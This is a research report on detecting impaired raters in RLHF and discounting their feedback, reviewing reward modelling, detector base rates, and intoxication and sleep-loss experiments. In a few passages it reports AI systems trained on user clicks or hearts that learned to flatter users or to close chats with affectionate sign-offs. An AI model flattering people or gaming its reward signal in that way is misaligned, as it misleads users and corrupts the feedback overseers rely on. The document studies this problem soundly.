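# Detecting impaired people and discounting their feedback: base rates and errors in learned reward models

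## Why an AI developer might discount feedback from an impaired person

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output, such as which of a language model's responses they like. Some of these people will be drunk, drugged or short of sleep when they give feedback. Impairment here means a temporary state that lowers a person's performance or judgement below their usual level.

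One proposal is to use a detector, a classifier that uses signals such as typing speed, errors or response time to estimate how likely a person is to be impaired. Feedback from suspected people would then count for less, or not at all. Researchers have mostly validated these detectors on volunteers whom they had made drunk or kept awake, but the proposal would have to work on ordinary feedback, which comes from a population in which intoxication is uncommon.

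### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer fine-tunes a language model on good responses written by people, then collects preference comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because they are much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developer then fits a reward model to these picks, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, an optimisation algorithm changes the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This last stage uses the reward model's scores in place of raters' judgments, so any flaw the reward model has learned from their picks also affects the language model's training.

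The bridge from picks to scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and σ turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter, β, measures how closely a person's choices follow the reward difference. The person picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the better response when β is very high.

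Suppose response A is better than response B by one unit of reward. Someone with a β of 3 will pick A 95% of the time, someone with a β of 1 will pick it 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 0.2 will pick it only 55% of the time. Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed picks most probable. If a developer had picks only from people with a β of 0.2 but assumed a β of 1, they would infer from the 55% a reward gap of 0.2, a fifth of the true gap.

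*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers commonly leave β out of the formula, which amounts to assuming that it is 1. A developer can't determine β from the comparisons alone, because doubling everyone's β and halving every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Determining it takes a calibration task in which the developer already knows the rewards. But an error in β that is the same for everybody only changes the scale of the scores. The case for discounting rests on differences in β between people, or between the same person at noon and at two in the morning.

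Those differences can have a large effect. Liu, Shi and Sun give a formula for how much information one comparison gives about the reward model. If β is added to that formula and the true gap is one unit, one pick from a person with a β of 1 gives about as much information as twenty picks from a person with a β of 0.2.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the assumed β is wrong. They simulated people with a known β who gave feedback on routes through small grid worlds. They then inferred the reward from five pieces of feedback at a time, using the true β, the default of 1, or a β fitted on twenty calibration queries. When the simulated person was very noisy, the default did much worse than the fitted value, which came close to the true one.

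Overestimating β damaged the inferred reward more than underestimating it did. If a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, but if the person never errs, it remains a best fit at any β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a lower β when in doubt.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for discounting, since it suggests that treating a sober person as a little drunk does less harm than treating a drunk person as sober. It applies only loosely to an AI developer, though. One bad answer can easily mislead a learner that has only five, but it probably matters less in a very large set of comparisons. The experiment also fitted β to a type of feedback and did not try to sort impaired people from unimpaired ones.

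### Random and systematic label error

A low β produces random label error, meaning mistakes that favour no particular kind of response. Systematic label error pushes judgements in one direction, so more data does not cancel it.

Suppose a developer collects comparisons between two equally good responses, one of which flatters the user, and a tenth of the comparisons come from drunk people. If the drunk people choose at random, the flattering response still wins about 50 comparisons in 100. If they choose it eight times in ten, it wins about 53 in 100, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove that bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that strain on paid raters could also bias their choices in one direction, but presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured.

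Feedback can be systematically wrong even when the people giving it are not impaired. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such feedback can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. Detecting drunk users would not have helped if sober users clicked the same way.

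The proposal depends heavily on whether impairment mainly adds noise or mainly adds systematic bias. Noise reduces precision, which a developer can recover by collecting more comparisons, but bias has to be removed or modelled. The parameter β has no direction, so it cannot represent bias exactly, although Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting it improved the inferred reward even for people with systematic biases.

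### Paid raters and product users

Developers collect feedback from paid raters and from users of their products. The raters work through comparisons on a shift. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, companies find them through general marketplaces for small online jobs, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or through firms that specialise in labelling data, such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Users press a button to show approval, at whatever hour they are using the product.

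*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the second kind. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict the chance that a response would earn a heart. Users react to one response at a time instead of choosing between two, so the model is a yes-or-no classifier and not a Bradley–Terry model, but its output serves as a reward in the same way. In a live test, the version of the chatbot that gave this reward the most weight received 28% more hearts. Strong optimisation also taught the chatbot to close conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

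Meta has also combined feedback from annotators and users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's social chat characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons. Predictions of user behaviour played a secondary role because the user data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried five user signals, including hearts, thumbs and written comments. It kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them only to select training examples.

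A detector would have different evidence for raters than for product users. A rater makes many judgements in a shift, so a developer could compare the rater's current pace with their usual pace and insert questions with known answers. A user who reacts with a heart to one message in a thousand leaves almost no record of judgement, though perhaps a lot of typing. Tiredness is the obvious concern for a rater on a long shift, while a product user may just as well be drunk.

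### What the proposal would do

A developer who suspected impairment could respond in two ways. Hard exclusion deletes every piece of feedback whose impairment score passes a threshold, so a small difference in score can determine whether a comparison counts fully or not at all. Soft down-weighting keeps all the feedback but gives suspected cases less influence in training, for instance by giving a comparison a third of the usual weight or a lower β in the Bradley–Terry formula.

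Ordinary quality control uses similar ideas. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, name exhaustion as one cause of poor labels and cite earlier studies reporting that noise affects more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets. In their model, an annotator either judges a comparison carefully or flips a coin, which is equivalent to a β of zero for that comparison. They propose monitoring annotators by self-consistency rather than by agreement with experts, because experts can legitimately disagree with an annotator about which response is better. This catches careless work whatever its cause, without having to identify anyone's state, which may be an advantage.

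Response time is harder to interpret. Psychologists often describe a choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence and decides once it reaches a threshold. In this model, decisions are faster when the options differ more in value. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) use this link to estimate from decision times how strongly a person prefers the chosen response. They treat a slow answer as a sign of a close call, whereas an impairment detector might treat it as a sign that the person is tired.

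A filter that deleted slow answers without allowing for the difficulty of the comparison could throw away some of the most useful data. Close comparisons can take longer to answer, and they tend to be more informative. Comparisons with a nearly certain outcome add little to what the developer knows, according to the information formula in Liu, Shi and Sun.

A developer who discounts an impaired person's feedback also assumes that the person's sober judgement is the right standard, which no detector can check. If someone prefers A while sober and B while drunk, the choices alone do not show which is the mistake. Most people would accept the assumption for arithmetic or medical advice, but it is less obvious for a joke, or when a drink has made someone less anxious about admitting what they like.

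### Measuring how well a detector works

Four quantities describe a detector's performance in use. The following table applies an invented detector to 1,000 invented pieces of feedback.

| | Person impaired | Person unimpaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all feedback that comes from impaired people, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of impaired cases that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unimpaired cases that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The 95 unimpaired cases that it does flag are false positives.

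Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly impaired. In this example it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flagged cases come from people who are not impaired. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table, but positive predictive value uses both columns, so it changes with prevalence even if the detector stays the same.

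Hard exclusion with this detector would cut the impaired share of the remaining feedback from 5% to about 1.2%, but it would also delete a tenth of the sober feedback. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the impaired comparisons were doing, and on whether the 95 wrongly deleted cases resemble the rest of the sober feedback or come mostly from a particular group, such as slow typists.

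### What developers have disclosed

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it weights feedback by the momentary state of the person giving it. Meta's and OpenAI's accounts don't mention the practice, though Anthropic's or Google's documentation could. Nie and colleagues list the properties by which Meta balanced its chat data, including language, region, conversation length and prompt difficulty, and describe filtering response pairs by differences in length and number of emoji. Nothing on the list concerns the condition of the user or the annotator. Han and colleagues applied no major filtering to their data on hearts. OpenAI describes its clicks as one of several reward signals and does not mention the state of the person clicking.

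This absence is weak evidence about what companies do internally. An online textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. It says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that outsiders who obtain such data often get timestamps but seldom a record of breaks, workload or time on task.

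Researchers recognise the problem in general terms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue as one cause of variation in human judgements, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that drift over time. Some published work comes closer to the proposal. In *Improving User Behavior Prediction* (2025), Ng, Jaidka and colleagues built a model that accounts for annotators' fatigue and speeding, but it predicts user behaviour from conversations rather than learning which AI responses people prefer. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Coimbra, concerns a system that takes mood and fatigue into account when choosing who should label an item.

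*Physiological feedback for predictive models*, a Microsoft patent application by Wang, Djuric and colleagues, covers using gaze, brain signals and pupil size to tell whether a user has noticed an error in a model's prediction. Those signals would register the person's reaction to the output, not whether the person is in a fit state to judge it.

There is no disclosed case of an AI developer discounting feedback from impaired people, so the evidence has to come from other fields: experiments with alcohol and sleep loss, surveys of how often people are intoxicated or short of sleep, and research on careless survey respondents and crowd workers.

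## Laboratory experiments on detecting induced intoxication and sleep loss

Researchers who induce impairment in volunteers can count a detector's mistakes because they know who is impaired, which an AI developer looking at ordinary feedback does not know.

In the experiments below, volunteers did tasks on a phone, copied text at a keyboard or drove a car. None of the experiments asked them to compare AI responses. The typing results matter most here because a developer could plausibly record typing.

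### Phone tasks after vodka

Mariakakis, Parsi and colleagues (2018), in *Drunk User Interfaces*, built a phone app that estimates blood alcohol from five short tasks. The user types a phrase, traces a passcode with a finger, and holds the phone flat while the camera measures their heart rate. They then touch the screen when a single square changes colour, and again when any one of four squares does (a choice reaction task). A full run with five rounds of each task took a little over four minutes.

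Fourteen volunteers aged 21 to 35 came to a quiet office for up to five sessions, by default at 4 pm on consecutive weekdays. On the first day they used the app only while sober. On each later day they used it sober, drank shots of vodka until a breathalyser showed that day's target, and used it again. The targets rose in steps from 0.02% to 0.08%, the usual legal limit for driving in the United States. Two people left early, so the analysis covers 67 sessions.

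The researchers trained their model on all the volunteers except one, tested it on that person, and repeated this for each volunteer, so that the model couldn't do well by recognising a familiar person's habits. They counted anyone with a blood alcohol level above 0.04% as drunk.

The researchers found early on that a model with no adjustment for the individual would not work, because people differ too much in ordinary ability. Comparing each session with the person's sober first day gave a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 61.8%, so nearly four in ten sober sessions produced a false alarm. People also got better at the tasks during the week, which a single baseline can't capture. Fitting a learning curve to all of a person's sober runs and measuring departures from it raised sensitivity to 87.9% and specificity to 91.2%.

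Elsewhere the paper gives 93.9% and 82.3% for what seems to be the same model, with the same tasks and threshold, and does not explain the difference. The false alarm rate is about one sober session in eleven with the earlier figures and more than one in six with these.

The paper reports percentages without counts, but all six are consistent with 33 drunk sessions and 34 sober ones. If these inferred counts are right, the test data were split almost evenly between drunk and sober, and about 20 of the 34 "sober" sessions followed some vodka, since only the 14 first-day sessions involved none. Some of the false alarms may therefore have been people who had been drinking, and the app might do better on people who had drunk nothing.

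Typing was one of the weaker tasks. The app's estimates from typing alone had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68 with the breathalyser readings, depending on how many rounds the model used. The typical error was 0.016 to 0.019 percentage points. Guessing 0.04% for every session would have given an average error of about 0.024 points, assuming that everyone hit their targets, so typing reduced the error by at most a third. The most informative typing measures were physical, such as how hard and how long the finger pressed and how far it landed from the centre of the key. The researchers wrote their own keyboard to record them.

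Choice reaction alone gave correlations of about 0.95, but that figure may be fragile. Adding the heart-rate task to choice reaction cut the correlation from 0.97 to 0.69, and extra information should not hurt a stable model that much. Everyone also took the doses in the same rising order, so the day of the week predicted the dose almost perfectly. If any effect of practice remained in the data, the model could have used it to predict the dose. Even if the result holds, a person choosing between two chatbot responses is not doing a choice reaction task, so a developer would have to interrupt them to get this signal.

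### Everyday phone use after soju

*S-ADL* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used tasks closer to what people normally do on a phone. Forty university students in South Korea, aged 20 to 32, followed scripts in which they replied to a text message to arrange a meeting, looked up the weather, transferred money, made a call and deleted a photo. They did this three times at each of three blood alcohol levels (zero, 0.03–0.04% and 0.07–0.08%), drinking soju, a Korean spirit, to reach the two higher levels.

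Lee and colleagues reported their results mainly as AUC (also called AUROC), the area under the curve that plots a detector's sensitivity against its false positive rate as its threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen impaired case a higher score than a randomly chosen unimpaired one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, developers cannot use it alone to work out how many false alarms to expect at the threshold they choose.

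The abstract reports an AUC and an accuracy of 81%, but they come from different models. The model that sorted runs into all three levels had an AUC of 0.814. The model that only separated the highest level from the other two had an accuracy of 81.4% and an AUC of 0.783. Two-thirds of the runs were at the lower levels, so always predicting "not heavily drunk" would have been 66.7% accurate.

Typing did better here than in the vodka experiment, at least in combination with other measures. The time between characters during the information search influenced the two-way model more than anything else. A model using just the search and the text-message reply, which together took less than a minute, was still 80% accurate. But with the text-message reply alone, the best model was right 64.7% of the time, which is worse than always giving the same answer. Writing a reply is probably the task in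 this experiment most like commenting on a chatbot's response.

### Typing after a sudden awakening

Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2015), in *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard*, studied ordinary typing on people's own laptops. Fourteen volunteers aged 20 to 39 copied out a Wikipedia article of their choice for 15 minutes at a time of day when they felt rested. That night they texted the researchers before going to sleep. The researchers phoned them 70 to 80 minutes later, when they were likely to be in deep sleep, and asked them to type for another 15 minutes. Everyone repeated both tests at least a week later.

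The detector used only how long each key stayed down, typically about a tenth of a second. Hold times depend less on the text and on typing skill than the gaps between keystrokes do. The researchers made a histogram of hold times for each stretch of typing. They summarised each session with two numbers, one for the most common hold time and one for how much the histogram changed from one stretch to the next. Groggy people held keys for longer, and their hold times were less steady.

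The classifier received the difference between two sessions by the same person and classified it as either a change from rested to groggy or no change in state. Its AUC was 0.93 in the first round and 0.91 in the second. The second round is the fairer test because the researchers had tuned their two measures on the first, although it involved the same 14 people. Typing speed alone reached an AUC of at most 0.73 in the first round and 0.79 in the second.

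This is the best result for typing in any of these experiments, but it concerns sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking and usually fades within 15 to 30 minutes. Giancardo and colleagues chose it because it is easy to induce, and they cite earlier work comparing its effect on performance to that of 24 hours without sleep. Even if the two impair performance to a similar degree, they may affect typing differently. A rater at the end of a night shift has been awake for many hours, while the participants had just been woken from deep sleep by phone. The groggy sessions were also all at night and the rested ones by day, so the experiment can't separate the effect of waking from that of the time of day.

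Other keystroke results are more modest. *Detection of Mental Fatigue in the General Population* adapted an algorithm for verifying a typist's identity to distinguish a person's tired typing from their rested typing. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.72 from a single session and 0.80 after four sessions in a simulation of continuous monitoring.

Research on typing and impairment is still at an early stage. *Cognitive Performance Measurements and the Impact of Sleep Quality* (2025) says that typing has been studied only briefly as a measure of how sleep affects performance. *Towards Intoxication Detection via Non-invasive Natural Typing* (2026), a conference abstract from July, argues that it should be possible to infer intoxication from irregular typing, since most people type fairly consistently. Giancardo and colleagues tested much the same idea on sleep inertia eleven years earlier.

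### Drunk driving in a simulator and on a test track

Two linked Swiss driving studies have stronger designs than the phone and keyboard experiments, and they show how much a study's design can affect its result. However, driving has less in common with giving feedback than using a phone or keyboard does.

Koch, Maritsch and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging driver vehicle and environment interaction*, had 30 drivers use a simulator for three half-hour blocks. The drivers were sober in the first block, and their blood alcohol level was about 0.06% in the second and 0.03% in the third. A camera tracked their eyes and head, and a classifier scored each 60-second window of driving. Its AUC was 0.88 for detecting any alcohol and 0.79 for detecting a level above 0.05%, the limit recommended by the World Health Organization. A classifier that used only steering, pedals and the car's movement had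 AUCs of 0.74 and 0.66.

The sober block always came first, so the drunk driving took place later in the day, and a classifier could have detected boredom, tiredness or growing familiarity with the route rather than intoxication. The researchers tried to limit this with training beforehand and breaks of one to two hours, but they had no group that stayed sober all day.

In *Moving Beyond the Simulator*, Deuber, Langer and colleagues (2025) added that group when they repeated the study in a real car on a closed track. They randomly assigned 54 drivers to three groups. Thirty-one drank vodka and orange juice, twelve drank plain orange juice without knowing whether it contained vodka, and eleven drank nothing and knew they were sober. A driving instructor with a second set of pedals sat beside each driver.

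For the 31 people who drank alcohol, the AUC was 0.84 for detecting any alcohol and 0.80 for detecting a level above 0.05%. When the researchers retrained the classifier with the two sober groups included and tested it again on the drinkers, the AUC for any alcohol fell to 0.80 and the AUC for a level above 0.05% did not change. This fall would be expected if the original classifier had relied partly on changes that happen over the day whether or not someone drinks. The fall was small, so the classifier was probably detecting mostly the effects of alcohol. The phone and keyboard experiments had no comparable check. Mariakakis and colleagues left out a placebo group because they had too few participants.

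A classifier with an AUC of 0.84 can still make many errors. At the standard threshold, the track classifier for any alcohol, trained only on the drinkers, flagged 28% of sober driving and missed 30% of driving at the lower alcohol level and 17% at the higher one. The classifier for the 0.05% limit flagged only 16% of sober driving but missed 36% of driving over the limit. Deuber and colleagues say that the false positive rate would have to fall before a car could stop itself on this evidence.

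These AUCs also call for caution because the researchers in both driving studies calculated the AUC for each driver separately and then averaged the results. The average therefore measures how well the classifier ranks a driver's drunk minutes above the same driver's sober minutes. A developer who applied one threshold to everybody would have a harder task, because some people behave when sober as others do when drunk.

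Driving research also provides little evidence on detecting sleep loss. Cars with drowsiness warnings have been on sale for years, but Koch and colleagues knew of very few camera-based detection studies in which the drivers were actually drowsy. Many datasets show people acting drowsy by yawning or nodding on request. None of the typing experiments described above kept volunteers awake all night. The evidence that a detector could recognise a rater who has not slept is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence that it could recognise a user who has been drinking.

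### How the designs raise apparent accuracy

The experiments use different signals, but they share several features that make detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. The following table shows two of these features and the number of people in each experiment.

| Experiment | People | Share of data from impaired people | Used each person's own baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariakakis and colleagues | 14 | About 49% above 0.04% (inferred) | Yes |
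| Lee and colleagues | 40 | 67% after any alcohol, 33% at the highest level | None described |
| Giancardo and colleagues | 14 | Half of typing sessions | Yes |
| Koch and colleagues | 30 | 67% after any alcohol, 33% above 0.05% | No |
| Deuber and colleagues | 31 drinkers, 23 sober | 66% after any alcohol, 33% above 0.05% (drinkers only) | No |

**Impairment was common** in these experiments because the experimenters induced it. In the main track analysis, the error rates above imply that about 84% of the minutes flagged for any alcohol came from someone who had been drinking. But flagging minutes at random would have been right 66% of the time, because 66% of all the minutes came from someone who had been drinking. The 84% figure is the detector's positive predictive value, which falls steeply when impairment is rare, as a later section shows. Even groups known for exhaustion are sleep-deprived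 less often than laboratory samples. *Sparse Longitudinal Functional Principal Component Analysis for Episodic Ambulatory Behavioral Assessments* (2026) analyses phone typing by first-year doctors in the United States, and only 6.4% of the observations came from doctors who had been awake for more than 17 hours.

The volunteers were healthy, as ethics committees rightly require when an experiment involves alcohol. Lee and colleagues screened their students for depression, stress, poor sleep and attention disorders. Giancardo and colleagues excluded anyone with arthritis in the hands, Parkinson's disease or a daily sedative prescription. Deuber and colleagues tested blood for signs of heavy drinking. So the detectors were never tested on sober people whose hands shake or who type slowly because of pain. Such people give ordinary feedback too, and they may be the most likely to trigger false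 alarms. The screening also removed heavy drinkers, who may show fewer signs at the same blood alcohol level.

**Some detectors compared people with their own sober or rested baseline.** In the vodka experiment, using several sober baselines instead of one raised specificity from 61.8% to 91.2%, a larger change than any other choice of method produced in that study. The keyboard detector cannot work without a rested session for comparison. A developer who compared regular raters with their own past work would have to know which earlier sessions were sober, because someone who usually gives feedback after a few drinks would otherwise have a drunk baseline.

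Mariakakis and colleagues sensibly held every session at about the same hour so that tiredness would not be confused with the effects of alcohol. As a result, they did not test whether the app could distinguish a drunk person from a sober but sleepy one. They acknowledge that the two can look alike, but suggest that the difference is not crucial for many uses, since neither person should be driving. The difference matters more for feedback, because many people are a little tired in the evening and a developer would not want to discard everything they say.

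Participants in each experiment all did the same task. The vodka volunteers typed set phrases with autocorrect switched off. Lee's students followed scripts, after at least three practice sessions. The keyboard volunteers copied text for 15 minutes, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 characters at their recorded speeds. By contrast, a person who prefers one response to another may give the developer only a single click. When they do type, they may be on a bus, writing in a second language, or using autocorrect that hides their mistakes, all of which change their typing without changing their judgement.

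These experiments left gaps between the alcohol levels they compared, which makes classification easier because nobody is near the boundary. Koch and colleagues recorded no driving between 0.03% and 0.05%, and Lee and colleagues left a gap between 0.04% and 0.07%. The simulator classifier for the 0.05% limit wrongly flagged 14% of sober driving, but 41% of driving at the lower alcohol level. Plenty of ordinary feedback comes from people who have had one glass of wine. On the other hand, these studies stopped at about 0.08% for safety, and someone far drunker than that would probably be easier to detect than any of the volunteers.

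These experiments had few participants. Deuber and colleagues had 148,596 windows of driving in their main analysis, but neighbouring windows overlapped by 59 seconds and all of them came from 31 drivers. Such small samples leave the results uncertain. If the vodka experiment's specificity of 91.2% means that 31 of 34 sober sessions were correctly classified, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 97%. The true false-alarm rate could then be as low as 3% or as high as 23%, even among people exactly like the volunteers. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same people contributed several sessions each.

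### Which results carry over

The experiments are good evidence that alcohol changes behaviour in ways that a machine can measure. The track study is the most convincing because drinking was randomly assigned and two groups stayed sober throughout. Its classifier also relied on known physiological effects of alcohol, such as smaller and less frequent rapid eye movements. The keyboard study provides similar evidence for sudden waking, but its design is weaker because of the difference between night and day. Observational data could not easily show these effects, because people who type at two in the morning after drinking may differ from other people in many ways besides the alcohol.

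Testing each detector on people left out of its training suggests only that it would work on another healthy volunteer who did the same tasks in the same room. The move from simulator to track was a broader test, with a real car, a cheaper camera and new drivers, and performance held up fairly well. But the researchers had to change the measurements and retrain the classifier on data from the track.

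Sensitivity is probably the published figure most likely to carry over to other settings, and only for similar doses and tasks, because it is measured on people who have been drinking and the experimenters produced that condition directly. Specificity is much less reliable because it depends on everyone who is not impaired, and the laboratories sampled a narrow and unusually healthy part of that group. AUC depends on both groups, so it has the same weakness even though it does not change with prevalence. Plain accuracy depends on the mix of drunk and sober cases the experimenter chose, so there is no reason to expect it to hold elsewhere.

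The researchers also set their priorities with driving and personal safety in mind. Mariakakis and colleagues regard a false alarm as a mild inconvenience and a missed drunk driver as a serious danger. Most of the students Lee and colleagues interviewed also worried more about misses. Someone filtering a large set of feedback might reasonably worry more about false alarms, since missing one comparison made by a drunk person does little harm.

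The researchers trained these detectors to recognise a blood alcohol level or a recent awakening, not poor judgement. Lee and colleagues note from earlier experiments that people with the same blood alcohol level differ widely in which mental abilities suffer and by how much, and that some abilities do not decline at all. A detector could therefore correctly identify that someone has been drinking even if that person still picks the better of two responses as reliably as when sober.

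## Laboratory experiments on how impairment changes choices

Discounting an impaired person's feedback makes sense only if impairment has made their judgement worse. Economists and psychologists have tested the choices of drunk and sleepy people, mostly with gambles and moral dilemmas rather than pairs of AI responses. Moderate impairment changed these choices less than one might expect.

### A test of consistency

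Experimenters cannot check whether a person is right to prefer apples to oranges, so economists test whether any stable set of preferences could have produced all of the person's choices. The formal condition is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* explains the test with a shopper who has $8 to spend on fruit. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and the shopper buys two apples and three oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys three apples and two oranges. Each basket costs $8 on the day the shopper buys it but would cost only $7 on the other day. So on each day the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and spent the remaining $1 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, no stable preference explains both choices.

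If the shopper had bought six apples and one orange on Monday, then one apple and six oranges on Tuesday, the two choices would not contradict each other. Each basket would have cost $13 on the other day, so the shopper would never have turned down a basket they could afford.

Economists score the severity of contradictions by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove them. The contradiction in the first example would disappear if the shopper had only seven-eighths of the money, which gives a score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect consistency. Contradictions can also run through a chain, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preference comparisons have no prices, so an AI developer would have to look for chains like this.

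Passing the test does not show that a choice was wise. Nematode worms choose between foods as if they were maximising utility, and a rater who always picked the longer response would pass too.

### Gambles under alcohol and at the wrong time of day

Researchers gave this test to customers at a bar. People with blood alcohol well above the legal driving limit satisfied GARP about as often as sober people. They also did about as well on the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when an identical third outcome is mixed into both. In a further experiment at the bar, men's attitudes to risk did not vary with blood alcohol. Women were more cautious than men at low levels but became more tolerant of risk at higher ones, and the researchers predicted that the gap would close at nearly twice the legal limit.

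Choices were no less consistent among people who drank more, and risk preference varied with drinking only among the women. But the experimenters did not assign how much each person drank, so the women who drank most may already have been the least cautious.

In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014; journal version 2017) avoided that problem by assigning people at random, although they studied sleepiness instead of alcohol. They used a questionnaire to find people who are naturally most alert in the morning or in the evening, then assigned each person to a session at 7:30 am or 10 pm. Of the 202 participants, 114 came at their better time of day and 88 at their worse one. The second group reported feeling sleepier.

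Each person split tokens between two accounts 50 times, knowing that a computer would pick one account at random and pay out only that one. A split that gave both accounts equal payoffs carried no risk, while putting everything in one account was a gamble. The relative price of the accounts changed each time, so the researchers could apply the fruit test directly.

The two groups were about equally consistent. In each, 13% of people had no contradictions, and scores above 0.9 were slightly more common in the sleepier group (83% versus 78%). But the sleepier group took more risk. The sure payment they valued as much as a gamble was 4.4 percentage points higher on average.

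The evidence for this change in risk-taking is weaker than the evidence on consistency. For the most unequal prices, the change was significant only in a one-sided test, and it lost significance when the researchers kept only the people with nearly perfect scores, which they attribute to the smaller sample. Noise could also look like a taste for risk in this task, because someone who aims for the safe split and misses ends up with a riskier one. Castillo and colleagues reply that noisier choices would have produced more contradictions and that clumsy people would have landed at the ends of the scale more often, but neither happened. This is a reasonable answer, though a little noise might not produce enough extra contradictions to detect among 202 people.

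The sleepier group took no longer to decide, either. A detector that looked for slow or inconsistent answers would have missed them, even though their choices had apparently changed.

*Is Cognitive Impairment Related to Violations of Rationality?* (Davis-Stober, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019) compared each person's choices between gambles when drunk and when sober. It looked for circular chains, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and used a statistical analysis to separate people with stable preferences who make errors from people whose preferences vary. Alcohol did not seem to play a major role in whether people contradicted themselves, but for a minority it changed how they perceived or chose between gambles with similar values.

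We would expect noisier judgment to cause errors on close calls like these. *A model of decision making under alcohol intoxication*, by McMullin, McCarthy and Davis-Stober, has two parameters, one of which makes drunk choices less consistent by adding noise to the person's mental picture of the options. If they are right, alcohol would impair close comparisons most, and these also tend to be the most informative for a reward model.

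Other experiments suggest that alcohol can push choices in a particular direction. Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, found in a controlled experiment that alcohol made people more cooperative, and more generous when sharing money with someone else. By contrast, Corazzini, Filippin and Vanin (2015), in *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, found that alcohol made people less generous and more impatient. It did not affect risk-taking once the researchers controlled for how much people valued money and how optimistic they were.

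In *Alcohol reduces aversion to ambiguity*, 100 drinkers chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds. Those with more alcohol in their blood picked the unknown odds more often. The researchers grouped people by measured blood alcohol, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of people who drink heavily rather than the effect of alcohol.

These experiments mostly measured different traits, and the two that measured generosity found changes in opposite directions. Developers therefore can't use these results to correct feedback from drunk people by subtracting a known bias.

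### Moral and social judgement

Moral judgement is closer to what raters do, since they often decide whether a response is harmful or offensive. Early results suggested that alcohol changes it. In two studies in French bars, with 61 and 42 customers, people with more alcohol in their blood were more willing to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The correlations were about 0.3.

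Such an answer would be hard to interpret even if alcohol caused it. Gawronski and Ng explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) that a person who agrees to push may care more about saving five lives, care less about the rule against killing, or be readier to act. The method they review separates these tendencies by giving people several versions of each dilemma. The versions vary in whether a moral rule forbids or requires acting, and in whether the benefits of acting are larger or smaller than the costs.

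*Alcohol and morality* (Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and Sorokowski, 2023) reports a much larger experiment than those in the bars. The researchers randomly assigned people to an alcoholic drink, a placebo that smelled of alcohol, or plain juice, and analysed the answers of 329 of them. The alcohol group's blood alcohol averaged roughly 0.05 to 0.07%. The wider project included the trolley problem and 48 more realistic dilemmas, and alcohol had no significant effect on answers to either. The alcohol group also did no worse than the juice group on a short set of problems in which the obvious answer is wrong.

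The two groups did differ on another measure, in which participants rated how much money they would need to do various repellent things, from 1 (would do it for free) to 7 (would never do it). For acts of cruelty, such as kicking a dog in the head, the drinkers averaged 6.01 and the juice group 6.33. For acts that people find degrading or impure, the averages were 5.43 and 5.98. The groups did not differ significantly on acts of unfairness, disloyalty or disrespect for authority.

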